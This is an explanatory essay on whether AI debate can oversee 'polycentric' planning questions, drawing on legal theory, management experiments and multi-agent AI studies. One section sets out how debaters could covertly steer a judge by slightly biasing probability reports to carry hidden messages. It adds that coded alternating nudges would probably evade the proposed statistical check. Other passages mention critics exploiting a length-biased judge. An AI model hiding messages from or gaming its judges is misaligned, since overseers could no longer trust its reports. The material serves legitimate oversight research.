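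They also needed a setting in which a few wrong answers would do little harm, because the sketch relies on retraining the system as it works and can tolerate some errors only if no small number of them is disastrous. Restricting the questions to less biased ones is part of their argument that the setting meets this condition.

Another weakness they identified, which seems especially serious for questions of value, is that a debater might use a word in different senses in different subclaims, so that the argument looks valid when it isn't. A judge who sees only the last subclaim may not notice. In a debate about ability groups, for example, "fair" could mean equal treatment in one branch and extra help for the weakest pupils in another. Some protocols catch this by cross-examining a debater about its earlier statements, but the prover-estimator debate used in the sketch does not.

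When UK AISI, the institute behind the paper, posted a version online, commenters questioned the paper's reliance on human judgment rather than the exclusion itself. One worried that debates would take judges far outside the questions they are used to. The commenter argued that people handle unfamiliar questions by doing philosophy, which is slow, and that they also accept bad philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Human judgment might therefore become unreliable under even modest pressure from a capable debater, on this view.

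Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, broadly shared the concern but was more hopeful. He compared formal theories in philosophy to Newton's physics, which is wrong but still works for a wide range of questions. The commenter objected that people can't yet say exactly where their philosophical theories stop working, and that an AI system that relied only on Newton's physics would be in serious trouble, particularly if it had adversaries. Irving answered that the limits of Newton's physics began to appear long before anyone had a better theory. Debaters might similarly be able to say when a question lies beyond a theory's range, even if they can't convey the correct theory to a judge, and the protocol would then leave the question unanswered.

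Another participant distinguished questions whose answers are merely hard to find from questions with "literally no ground truth," and put ethics in the second group. On this view, choosing a bad way to settle moral questions could waste most of the value of the future, but that is a separate problem from getting debate to work. This amounts to a defense of the exclusion, but it goes too far for questions like the library fines one, where people agree on the purpose and argue mostly about facts.

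Limiting debate to AI research may not avoid flawed judgment either. A year later, Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the sketch's four authors, argued that the problem is common in AI safety research. The limit also excludes questions by subject rather than structure. It would exclude the library fines, which debaters could probably handle, but might allow a plan for dividing a laboratory's computers among 20 experiments, even though the value of each experiment may depend on which others go ahead.

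## Which questions of strategy are polycentric, and what experiments show

A strategy is a set of choices about how to use limited means to reach a goal when other people may react. The choices usually have to fit together, so strategy questions are probably polycentric more often than questions of value.

Suppose someone opening a bakery has to choose between a large shop and a small one, and between cheap bread and expensive bread. A large shop needs many customers, so it goes well with cheap bread, while a small shop does better with expensive bread. The supermarket across the street will cut its own bread prices if the bakery is both large and cheap, because only then would it lose many customers. The monthly profits, in thousands of dollars, might be:

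| Plan | If nobody reacts | If the supermarket reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Large shop, cheap bread | 10 | 2 |
| Large shop, expensive bread | 3 | 3 |
| Small shop, cheap bread | 5 | 5 |
| Small shop, expensive bread | 8 | 8 |

If nobody reacts, the right size for the bakery depends on the price of its bread, and the right price depends on the size. The baker therefore has to compare complete plans, and the best one is a large shop selling cheap bread. The supermarket's price cut makes that plan the worst, but it also makes the problem easier. A small shop is now better at either price, and expensive bread is better in either size of shop, so the baker can decide size and price separately.

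In other cases a competitor's reaction makes two otherwise independent choices depend on each other, so a planner who ignores reactions may misjudge whether the question is polycentric. But whether the supermarket would cut its prices is a question of fact, which two debaters could argue about in the ordinary way.

### A deadline and a budget

Some strategy questions have a decisive point. Suppose an AI laboratory plans to release a product in ten weeks, after an outside company has tested it for safety. The testers can't start for three weeks, and they need eight. Testing would end a week after the planned release, so the plan fails however good the rest of it is, and a judge can see this by checking two dates. The late passport in the holiday example is the same kind of point.

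The point is decisive only as long as the plan stays fixed. If the other debater replies that a second testing company could start tomorrow for twice the price, the laboratory would have to find the extra money, and the debate may turn to its budget.

A budget question may have no decisive point. Suppose the laboratory has to divide $10 million among research, safety testing and hiring. Each project costs $1 million in research and $1 million in testing, and the laboratory can use only tested results. Its present staff can handle two projects, and each further project needs $1 million for new staff. Last year the laboratory had only $4 million and spent it all on research and testing for two projects.

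If the debaters consider one budget line at a time and assume the others stay fixed, they will find no reason to increase any of them. More money for research would be useless because nobody is free to do the work and there is no money to test the results. More money for testing would be useless because there would be nothing more to test, and new staff would have nothing to do. All three claims are true, so the judge leaves every line unchanged, and the laboratory completes two projects with $6 million unspent. With $2 million more in each line, it would have completed four.

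The debaters could instead assume that the other two lines will get whatever they need. Research, testing and hiring could then each make good use of the whole $6 million. The judge would hear three sound arguments and award a total of $18 million, though the laboratory has only $6 million. The judge can get the right answer only if the debaters are allowed to change all three lines together.

Now suppose a rival starts recruiting the same people, which raises the cost of staff for each further project to $2 million. Four projects would cost $12 million, so the laboratory can complete only three, for $8 million. It should therefore spend less on research and testing than before, although neither has become more expensive.

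This example is much simpler than a real budget because it measures success by the number of completed projects. The people who run a laboratory may disagree about how much a project is worth compared with a more thorough test, and some may think the laboratory should be doing something else entirely.

### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber called problems on which people disagree in this way "wicked". They contrasted them with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, where it is clear what the task is and when it is finished.

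Planners can't fully describe a wicked problem until they have some idea of how to solve it. If people blame a city's crime on poverty, they will look for different remedies than if they blame it on poor policing. There is no complete list of remedies, and a remedy can be better or worse but not correct. Planners stop because they run out of time or money, not because they have solved the problem. They also can't experiment freely, since a city that builds a highway to see how it works can't easily remove it.

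Wicked problems often have interacting parts, but a polycentric problem need not be wicked. The museums that shared the Timken paintings knew exactly what they had to divide and were finished once they had divided it. The laboratory's budget, as described above, is also tame.

Rittel thought people should deal with wicked problems by arguing about them. No one person can keep track of everything that matters, and those involved have to agree on their goals as well as on the facts. In 1970 he and Werner Kunz proposed an issue-based information system, a shared record of the questions a problem raises, the possible answers, and the arguments for and against each. Anyone could add a new question when an argument raised one, and the system had no judge.

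This is close to the opposite of Fuller's advice, which was to leave polycentric problems to managers and bargainers because no issue in them stays fixed. Rittel saw this instability as a reason to argue, because people find out what the issues are by arguing.

However, Fuller's litigants need to know what they must prove to win, while participants in Rittel's kind of discussion need only say something useful. In the budget debate, the statement that new testers would have nothing to test is a poor reason for spending nothing on testing, but it shows that testing and research have to grow together. Once people have collected a few facts like this, someone can work out the right budget from them.

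Fuller could accept all this, since he never denied that managers should listen to people before deciding. He could also point out that Rittel's method leaves open who decides. The discussion has no natural end, so whoever can stop it has a good deal of power over the result. Unlike litigants, the participants also have no right to an answer.

Fuller's view in this disagreement fits AI debate better. AI debate ends in a verdict and rewards debaters for winning, so a debater has no reason to mention a fact that would improve both sides' plans unless it can use the fact to attack the other side. Companies have experimented with getting useful information out of opponents in roughly this way.

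### Plans and counterplans in companies

Richard Mason proposed a method called dialectical inquiry in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969). One side presents a plan and the other presents a counterplan based on opposing assumptions. They debate in front of the managers, who then form their own plan, which may differ from both. Mason wanted a planning method to expose the assumptions behind a plan and suggest better ones. He tried dialectical inquiry on the strategy of RMK Abrasives and reported that it exposed hidden assumptions.

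Mason's later collaborator Ian Mitroff saw the debate as a way for people "to discover and to invent entirely new alternatives," according to Simko's *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (1992). Mitroff denied that the purpose was to pick the best of several options, and Rittel would probably have shared his view.

The evidence from companies was weak. *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* (1978) pointed out that managers generally liked the method, but that nobody had shown it led to better plans. The field studies had no comparison groups, so managers who did well after a debate might have done as well without one.

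Richard Cosier and his colleagues therefore tested the question in laboratory experiments. They added a second adversarial method, devil's advocacy, in which a critic attacks a plan without offering another. In one experiment that Simko describes, 108 business students each ran an imaginary shop with two products and made eight rounds of decisions about prices, product mix, advertising and promotions. Some received an expert's plan, some a plan with a critique, some a plan with a counterplan, and some no advice. The students with the critique made higher profits than those with the counterplan or the plan alone in all three markets tested, and higher profits than those with no advice in two of the three.

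The experiment is useful because it measured success by profit and because the choices probably interacted (the best price for a product likely depends on how heavily the shop advertises it). But it wasn't a fair test of Mason's method, because the students read a counterplan and didn't take part in a debate. Simko makes the same complaint about a later study in which planners at the charity United Way received a case by mail and worked on it alone. Judges rated the plans written with a counterplan lowest and found them too cautious.

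### Experiments with groups

In an experiment published in 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of MBA students study a business case, argue face to face and recommend what the company should do. Some groups used dialectical inquiry, some used devil's advocacy and the rest worked toward a consensus. Judges with a background in management then rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them.

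Both adversarial methods produced better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decisions.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found similar results among middle managers who used one of the three methods repeatedly. The adversarial groups again made better decisions than the consensus groups and were again less willing to accept them, but this time the two adversarial methods did equally well. With practice, all the groups made better decisions more quickly, and their members reacted more favorably.

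One explanation is that a consensus group wastes some of what its members know. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's recommendations with those its members made individually. The adversarial groups did significantly better than their average member, but the consensus groups did not.

Charles Schwenk's 1989 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found neither adversarial method better than the other, according to Simko. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) later reported an experiment in which groups that used devil's advocacy considered more solutions to a case and chose better ones than groups that used dialectical inquiry or an expert's plan. The experiment did not establish why devil's advocacy helped more, but the counterplan in dialectical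 inquiry may lead people to think that there are only two options.

The finding about satisfaction is less secure. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) repeated the 1986 experiment with a computerized business game instead of a written case. Sixteen groups of four students played for a semester and eight groups of four managers played for a day. This time people preferred the adversarial methods, and many found the debates exhilarating. The groups that used dialectical inquiry spent more on factories and on research and development. Chanin and Simko took this as a sign of long-term thinking, but a company can also invest too much. Each method had only four student groups and two manager groups.

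Simko's dissertation used the same game with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, and measured how well their imaginary companies performed. Groups that used dialectical inquiry did better than groups that used consensus. So did groups whose two halves swapped plans before the debate and argued for each other's proposals. Compared with ordinary dialectical inquiry, swapping made little difference to performance but greatly reduced the conflict people felt. An AI system that plays both sides of a debate in training does something similar.

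These results are fairly encouraging for AI debate, because a business strategy has many parts that depend on each other, and groups that argued about it generally did better than groups that sought agreement. The lower acceptance would also matter less, because AI debaters don't have to carry out the plan, although the people who do might still resent it.

In AI debate a judge picks the winner, but in these experiments the people who argued also made the decision, and they could combine the two plans or abandon both. The groups also argued over complete plans, so the experiments provide no evidence that debating one part at a time would work. None of them varied how strongly the parts interacted. In most of them, the only measure of a good strategy was the opinion of judges, who may have preferred recommendations that came with a full account of their assumptions.

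### AI systems that debate facts and forecasts

Most studies of AI debate have not involved plans. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a factual claim was true, and a person judged. Carro and colleagues likewise used pairs of statements, one true and one false. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), a paper about designers, studies of AI systems as devil's advocates also favor tasks whose answers researchers can check. One reason it gives for trying AI in this role is that people often argue weakly for a position they don't hold.

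Forecasting is a little closer to strategy. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three AI models forecast 202 yes-or-no events, read each other's reasoning and then revise their forecasts. They scored the forecasts by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most. When the three models came from different companies and had the same information, reading each other's reasoning cut the log loss from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4 percent. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

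Copies of a model may do better if they have different information. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small OpenAI model forecast the answers to 375 questions from a prediction market, with up to 30 documents for each question. All three copies saw the same half of the documents, and the researchers divided the rest among them. After reading each other's reasons, the copies were right 77.9 percent of the time, 4 to 8 percentage points better than the strongest rival methods. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when every copy had the same documents.

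Schneider and Schramm also gave each model different information and found no clear extra benefit. But this information didn't improve the forecasts even when a model had all of it, so the models probably had little worth sharing.

Although the forecasters in both studies cooperated and no judge chose between them, the results suggest that two copies of one model with the same evidence may have little to add to each other's analysis. This could be a serious problem for a debate about strategy, where one side has to find a reaction or connection that the other missed.

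Forecasting is also easier to test than planning. Each question had a single answer that eventually became known, and nothing the forecasters decided could affect it. To choose a budget by forecasting, the laboratory in the earlier example would need a separate forecast for each of the 28 ways to divide the extra $6 million in whole millions. Afterward, it could check only the forecast for the division it had chosen.

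### AI systems that discuss policies and budgets

Two systems from 2026 come closer to Rittel's idea of argument. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that play the roles of people affected by a policy and debate it. An agent must quote any argument it objects to, and an unanswered objection stands. If the agents still disagree at the end, the system reports the disagreement and the reasons for it, and leaves the decision to officials.

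*OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person argues with AI characters, one of which may be a devil's advocate. The system arranges the arguments in a diagram and scores the policy from 0 to 1 based on the strength of the arguments for and against it. The user enters one policy claim at a time. Someone who entered "spend more on research" in the laboratory example would probably see a low score, for the same reasons that misled the judge. Neither paper measures whether its system leads to better policies.

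The nearest thing to a test on an interdependent plan is a budgeting experiment in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first had AI agents write policies in ordinary language. The agents agreed almost at once, perhaps because a general statement can include something for everyone. The researchers then asked groups of agents to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. For privacy, these were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. Each agent spoke for one simulated person and sent one message per round, and another AI agent redrafted the whole budget after each round. From the second round on, the agents therefore had a complete package to discuss, much as the parties did under Fuller's tentative award.

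In 5,947 of these discussions, the researchers measured how close the final budget came to what each person had wanted. They scored similarity as 100 minus half the sum of the differences in percentage points. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group split it equally, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the score is 80. People got more of what they wanted if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. None of these has anything to do with whether the budget is good. A judge who relied on such a discussion would risk rewarding length, as the judge did in the early runs by Kenton and colleagues.

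The researchers then recruited 746 people, who each tried three procedures and rated them on a scale of 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.6 for joining a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 for having an agent speak for them and 6.1 for telling a single AI system what they wanted. Some participants felt that their agent had given in too easily, and one wrote that it had been "steamrolled."

The four priorities may well interact, since consent forms matter less if companies collect less data. But the experiment measured only whose wishes prevailed and how people felt about it, so it can't show whether the groups took such connections into account. Anthis and colleagues say their task was too simple to reveal much about changes in what a group decides. No experiment described here has tested whether AI debate helps a judge choose a good plan when its parts depend on each other.

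## Which of the court's difficulties AI debate inherits, and how the protocol could change

People can use AI debate in two ways, and Fuller's objections to courts apply to them differently. A developer can use thousands of verdicts to train an AI system, as Irving and colleagues proposed, in which case no single verdict decides anything. A town council could also hold one debate about whether to cut the night buses and act on the verdict. The people who ride those buses would be affected parties, just as they would be in a court case. In either use, developers can change the rules of AI debate much more easily than anyone can change the rules of a court, so AI debate may be able to avoid some of the court's difficulties, though the changes would have drawbacks.

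### People who are not in the room

Nobody in B's leukemia case could argue for the unknown patients who would have lost out if the health authority had paid for her treatment. AI debate does better here because a debater doesn't need a client. It can point out what else £75,000 would buy, and it has a reason to whenever this would help it win. That may be enough for training, where the aim is an accurate verdict and it doesn't matter who supplied the information.

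A debater has no reason to mention an interest that doesn't help its side. If two debaters defend rival bus plans that both cut service after midnight, neither gains by bringing up nurses who finish work at 2 a.m. A developer could reward debaters for naming people whom both plans harm, but the judge would also have to hear about many trivial harms.

For a public decision, giving the nurses a hearing also differs from having information about them. A nurse who attends can say that the debater has misunderstood her, or that she would accept an earlier bus but not a taxi voucher. Fuller defined adjudication by this kind of participation, but an AI system that argues for her participates in her place.

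Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, tried to keep people in control of AI systems that speak for them. Their public website gives each user an agent, which interviews the user, keeps a written memory of the answers and joins discussions while the user is away. Users can correct anything the agent has written. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions, only 8 revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, but Low and colleagues did not measure how accurate the opinions were. Correcting an agent's memory changes only its future opinions, so a user with a busy agent has more old mistakes to find and fix.

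Before the verdict, a council could let affected people read the case made on their behalf and object to it, though this would take time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys, a problem much like the dialysis shortage in Durban. Many rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and advocates led to a formula with ten factors. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

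The two uses of debate can also overlap. If a council takes advice from a system trained through debate, it matters whether people like the nurses ever came up in those debates.

### Debating whole packages

A family choosing a place, a month and a budget for a holiday can't debate "should we go in July?" on its own, but they could require each debater to propose a complete holiday. Alice proposes a cabin in Canada in July for $5,000, and Bob proposes Portugal in May for $4,000. Bob may object that the grandparents can't travel in July. If he wants to argue that June would be cheaper, he has to say where the family would go in June and what it would cost, and the judge then compares that whole plan with Alice's. The debaters have a fixed issue because the judge always chooses between two complete holidays, much as Fuller's tentative award gave the parties to an arbitration a fixed issue.

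This works only if someone proposes a good package. With 10 places, 12 months and 5 budgets, there are 600 possible holidays, and the debaters may mention four. The judge could correctly pick the best of those four and still send the family on a poor holiday. A developer can reward Bob for any package that the judge prefers to Alice's, which gives him a reason to keep looking. But two copies of one model may both get stuck on a package that no small change would improve, and miss better ones. It would probably be better for several different systems, or planning software, to generate the packages. That takes more computing, and the debate would then be choosing among packages found mostly by other means.

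Judging also gets harder, because the judge has to weigh everything about two holidays at once. The task is easier when a package only has to meet a list of requirements. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference organizer who checks a schedule by picking a requirement at random, such as that a certain speaker has only one talk at a time. If the schedule has *J* requirements and breaks at least one, a single random check catches it with a probability of at least 1/*J*. (In a debate, an opponent who has found the conflict can simply point to it.)

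But people make mistakes even in simple checks, which Zhang and colleagues allow for. Each extra check makes a bad schedule less likely to pass, but it also makes a good one more likely to be wrongly rejected. If the organizer gets each check right 98 percent of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of making no mistakes in 50 checks is only about 36 percent. Passing every check would show that the schedule works, but not that it is the best one available.

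Another option is to let one side propose and the other choose, as when one museum divides the paintings into two piles and the other picks one. No judge has to compare the piles, but the method depends on each side caring about what it gets. AI debaters have no stake in the paintings, so a designer would have to give each debater one museum's scores to maximize. A computer with both sets of scores could compare the divisions directly, so the method is more useful when real museums keep their preferences private.

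### What honest debaters can still steer

A lawyer who never says anything false can still influence a judge by choosing which facts to emphasize. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves that AI debaters can do something similar. Suppose a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and the bridge has a dozen serious defects, any of which would win the debate. By picking the defects that suggest neglected maintenance, the debater can leave the judge with a correct verdict and also an opinion about who is to blame, a question nobody debated.

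The proof concerns a protocol in which a debater works through a long calculation whose steps each produce a 1 or a 0. At each step the debater reports the probability of a 1, and the protocol draws the result at random with that probability. An opponent can challenge any report, and the judge then tests it and rules against the debater if the error is above a set limit. A debater can send a hidden message, such as "yes, it was the maintenance," by shifting every report slightly upward for yes or slightly downward for no.

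In a simplified example, the true chance of a 1 is 50 percent at each of 10,000 steps, and the debater reports 51 percent to signal yes or 49 percent to signal no. The record will contain about 5,100 ones for yes and about 4,900 for no. Chance usually moves the count by less than 100, so a reader can tell the two messages apart even though each report is off by only one percentage point. The protocol tolerates only much smaller errors, so a real debater would need many more steps. Holland and colleagues proved that a debater who nudges the reported chances by a small enough amount wins almost as often as an honest one. The information in the record grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the nudge, until a reader can recover the whole message.

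The paper contains no experiments. It measures how much a reader could learn from the record, not whether a judge would notice the message or be misled by it. Some of what the judge learns this way might be useful.

Holland and colleagues did not discuss polycentric problems, where steering is probably more serious. For example, a debater who controlled the order in which the judge considered the four paintings could favor one museum without making a false statement. Debating complete packages removes this opportunity, but debaters still choose which packages to mention.

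Holland and colleagues address this by letting the opponent challenge a run of reports as well as a single one. By averaging over 100 reports, the judge can detect a steady nudge about a tenth as large as it could from one report. Under this rule, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60 percent of the time, while a debater whose steady nudges are large enough to detect wins less than 1 percent of the time. However, the judge has to check all 100 reports instead of one. The test also detects only nudges that lean consistently in one direction, so a debater that alternated the direction of its nudges according to a code would probably pass.

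A simpler precaution is to have both debaters submit their packages before either argues, and then to repeat the debate with the order reversed. This doubles the number of debates but needs no statistics.

### More than two sides

A lawsuit often has two sides even when the problem has more, as in the Norwalk school case, and AI debate has the same weakness. If one debater defends the bus company's plan and the other defends the finance department's, a plan that neither the company nor the department wants may never come up.

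Adding debaters changes their incentives. With three, two of them may do better by attacking the third and ignoring each other's mistakes. The theorems about honest debaters assume two opposing debaters and don't automatically apply to more.

The policy systems KITA AI and OMOUAI avoid this problem because neither trains its agents to win. In KITA AI, an AI model can list the affected groups and give each agent a set of values. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that no later step can restore a group left off that list, so whoever draws it up has a lot of influence. They ran the system on a new policy question, on a past policy debate using only web sources from before it ended, and on an altered version of a past debate to see whether the proposals changed accordingly. They did not report how well it did in any of these runs, and they warn against treating its output as a consultation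 with the public.

Vasileiou and colleagues guarantee that a user's intervention in OMOUAI always moves the policy's score in the direction the user intends. This makes the score easy to challenge but doesn't show that it is right, and they reported no tests with users.

More agents may not bring more distinct opinions either. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 is a complete match. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 interview-based opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with "Technical safety governance is." Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar.

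A compromise would keep two debaters but make them respond to objections and packages from other people, or from AI agents where people can't take part. Each debater would still gain by exposing the other's mistakes. The debates would be longer, and someone would still have to decide whose objections count.

### Declining to answer

Judges sometimes refuse a case or leave part of it to someone else, and an AI debate protocol can be equally cautious. Prover-estimator debate rejects arguments that rest on unstable decompositions, whether they are true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a single stable decomposition is enough, so Alice has a reason to look for one. If she has written a program, for example, Bob may suspect a bug without finding it. She can respond with enough tests that her case doesn't depend on any one of them.

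Rejecting an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. If Alice fails to prove that a bridge is safe, it may still be safe. UK AISI therefore leaves unstable questions unanswered. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the reviewer rejects any claim they can't check in the available time. The method also excludes statements that are neither true nor false, so it would probably exclude the question of which museum deserves the better pair of paintings.

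Rejecting unstable arguments does not keep out polycentric questions, since a question can be polycentric without being sensitive to small errors. A protocol would therefore need a separate objection for them. If Alice argues that the family should go on holiday in July, Bob could reply that the answer depends on where they go, and prove it with two examples by showing that July is the best month for Canada and the worst for Portugal. The judge would check both examples and, if Bob was right, tell the debaters to propose complete holidays instead. Bob could also use this objection to stall, since almost every decision depends a little on others, so the rules would have to require that both examples be serious options.

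Other questions are unsuitable because people judge them badly. In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving proposed letting Bob replace the human judge's answers with his own on a small share of questions, say 1 percent. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob changes.

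In a comment on the proposal, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could set this percentage without correct answers to compare with people's judgments. One reply suggested having teams of experts spend longer on the questions, which would give some idea of how often ordinary judgments are wrong. It also suggested raising the percentage until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it a little. A percentage chosen the second way would reflect what developers need from the system, which may have little to do with how often people are mistaken.

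A developer can leave a question out of training fairly easily, although the system then gets no practice on some of the questions where people most need help. A council has less freedom because it must have a budget by a certain date. If the debate ends without an answer, the council will probably repeat last year's budget or defer to whoever runs its finances.

### Errors that spread through training

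A court's mistake spreads when later judges follow it, though they can also narrow the ruling. In AI debate, no judge has to follow an earlier verdict, but during training each verdict changes the system slightly, and these changes affect its answers to questions that nobody has debated.

Suppose a judge is wrong in 100 of 1,000 training debates. If the errors are random, they should mostly cancel out. But suppose all 100 occur in debates about shared budgets, because the judge approves each item without considering the others. The error rate is still 10 percent, but the system learns to win by arguing for one item at a time.

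Judges' mistakes on polycentric problems are probably systematic in this way. A judge who takes the paintings one at a time will break up the pairs whenever the scores resemble those in the example, however carefully they consider each painting. Training on such verdicts would therefore probably reinforce the mistake. No experiment described here has measured this effect, though Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when their critic learned to exploit a judge that mistook length for correctness.

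Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch than those in human research. Training favors mistakes that reviewers miss, the mistakes may not resemble human ones, and systems with the same weights and training data may all make the same mistake. Human evaluators also make errors, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can make these errors systematic.

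Repeating a debate helps only if the errors are independent. Under UK AISI's safety plan, each finished research paper would be debated several times and used only if it passed every time. If a false paper has an independent 10 percent chance of passing each debate, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five. But if 10 percent of false papers contain a kind of error that the judge never notices, and the judge catches all the others, the chance stays at 10 percent however often the debate is repeated.

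UK AISI would also keep training the system while it is in use, so that developers could correct its habits. This is quicker than waiting for a new lawsuit, but less precise. A judge who narrows a precedent can name the earlier case and explain what was wrong with it, while a developer usually can't tell which verdicts led to a bad habit. Developers could look for such habits by rearguing a sample of old debates as complete packages, though they would have to pay people to judge the same questions twice.

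### The case for learning from adjudication

Some legal scholars think AI developers should learn more from courts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges. A judge extends the pattern of past cases to a new one, much as a model extends the patterns in its training data. When past cases allow several answers, judges turn to principles such as justice, and developers likewise train models to follow principles such as fairness. Lawyers and developers both have to write rules in ordinary language for situations they can't foresee.

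*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo 2024) explains how cases make such rules clearer. In an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a town bans vehicles from its park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles or an ambulance. Fuller, arguing with Hart, asked whether it would cover a military truck mounted as a memorial. Each decision settles one doubtful case, and over time the decisions clarify what the rule means. People can also agree on the outcome of a case for different reasons, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

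Caputo suggests using cases to clarify what members of the public mean when they choose principles for an AI system. Someone who supports "fairness" would see AI-written examples of that principle in use and mark the ones that match what they meant. This would show developers where people who chose different principles agree in practice. Caputo wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet tested the idea.

A collection of settled cases could help AI debate handle vague words. A judge who had read 20 examples of fair and unfair ability groups would be more likely to notice a debater using "fair" in two senses. The collection would help less with polycentric problems. Disputes about vague words can be settled one case at a time, because whether the ambulance may enter the park doesn't depend on what the town decides about the truck. A polycentric case would have to settle a whole package of connected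 decisions, such as a hospital's complete dialysis guidelines, and courts have decided relatively few of these.

The comparison with judges also leaves out the fact that the system being trained in AI debate is an advocate. Fuller objected that advocates in a polycentric dispute don't know what to prove, and better-trained judges would not solve that problem.

### Debate as a check on bargains and plans

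Fuller wanted to leave polycentric problems to bargaining and management, but AI debate could still examine the results. If two museums agree on how to divide their paintings, Bob can look for another division that both would prefer. If software assigns channels to television stations, he can argue that its designers left out viewers who will lose their local news. In both examples the allocation already exists, so the debaters have a fixed issue, as the court did with the Durban hospital's guidelines.

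A successful objection doesn't repair the package. The museums have to bargain again, or the engineers have to rerun the software, and the new result may have its own faults. There may not be time for another round.

### The Habermas Machine

AI systems have made another method possible, which is to search for a statement that everyone in a group can accept. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

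1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An AI model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the best drafts.
4. The people rank those drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the people rank these too.

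In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's statements with a human mediator's and preferred the system's 56 percent of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, and their statements were about 20 words shorter on average. People still endorsed the system's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

The process also brought people's opinions closer together. The researchers scored each group by how far its larger side outnumbered its smaller one, so a split of 80 to 20 percent scored 60. This score rose by about 8 points on average after groups used the system but did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. The statements also reflected minority opinions. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29 percent of the members, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in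 the first statements and about 36 percent after the criticisms.

The researchers then had a representative sample of 200 people from the UK use the system to discuss nine questions over three weeks. The results were similar. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent. The questions also included the retirement age, free childcare and climate change. A government's choices on these compete for money, but the groups discussed them one at a time. The experiment shows that the system can find agreement on separate questions, but provides little evidence about packages.

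People may also agree on a package that can't work. Suppose half the residents of a district want to close its small schools and pay for buses to a large one, and the other half want to keep the small schools and cut the buses. The district can afford either plan, but it can't afford both the small schools and the buses. A statement designed to please everyone might still promise both.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) worry that larger groups would get short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in groups of ten. People could inspect the statements at each stage. But if each table settled on a different workable plan, combining the plans could produce the same mixture of schools and buses.

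They also suggest that AI critics or debaters could check the final statement, because nobody can easily tell whether it reflects 1,000 opinions faithfully. Bob could point to an opinion in it that no participant had expressed, or to a promise that exceeds the budget. This seems a promising use of debate, but nobody has tested it on the Habermas Machine.

Later evidence comes mostly from Habermolt, where AI agents write the statements themselves and rank them with a similar voting rule. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement from the same opinions in ten discussions. Two AI models judged how well each statement represented the agents, compared with a standard one, and how practical it was:

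| Method | Share of comparisons won on representing the agents (by judge) | Practicality, from 1 to 5 (by judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own method | 62% and 93% | 2.2 and 1.5 |
| One AI model told to be specific | 26% and 87% | 3.9 and 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that statements can't easily be both representative and practical. The scores from the model that rated representation lower strongly support this, but the other model's representation scores differed only slightly between the two methods. A designer who relied on the second model's scores could gain a lot of practicality for a small loss of agreement.

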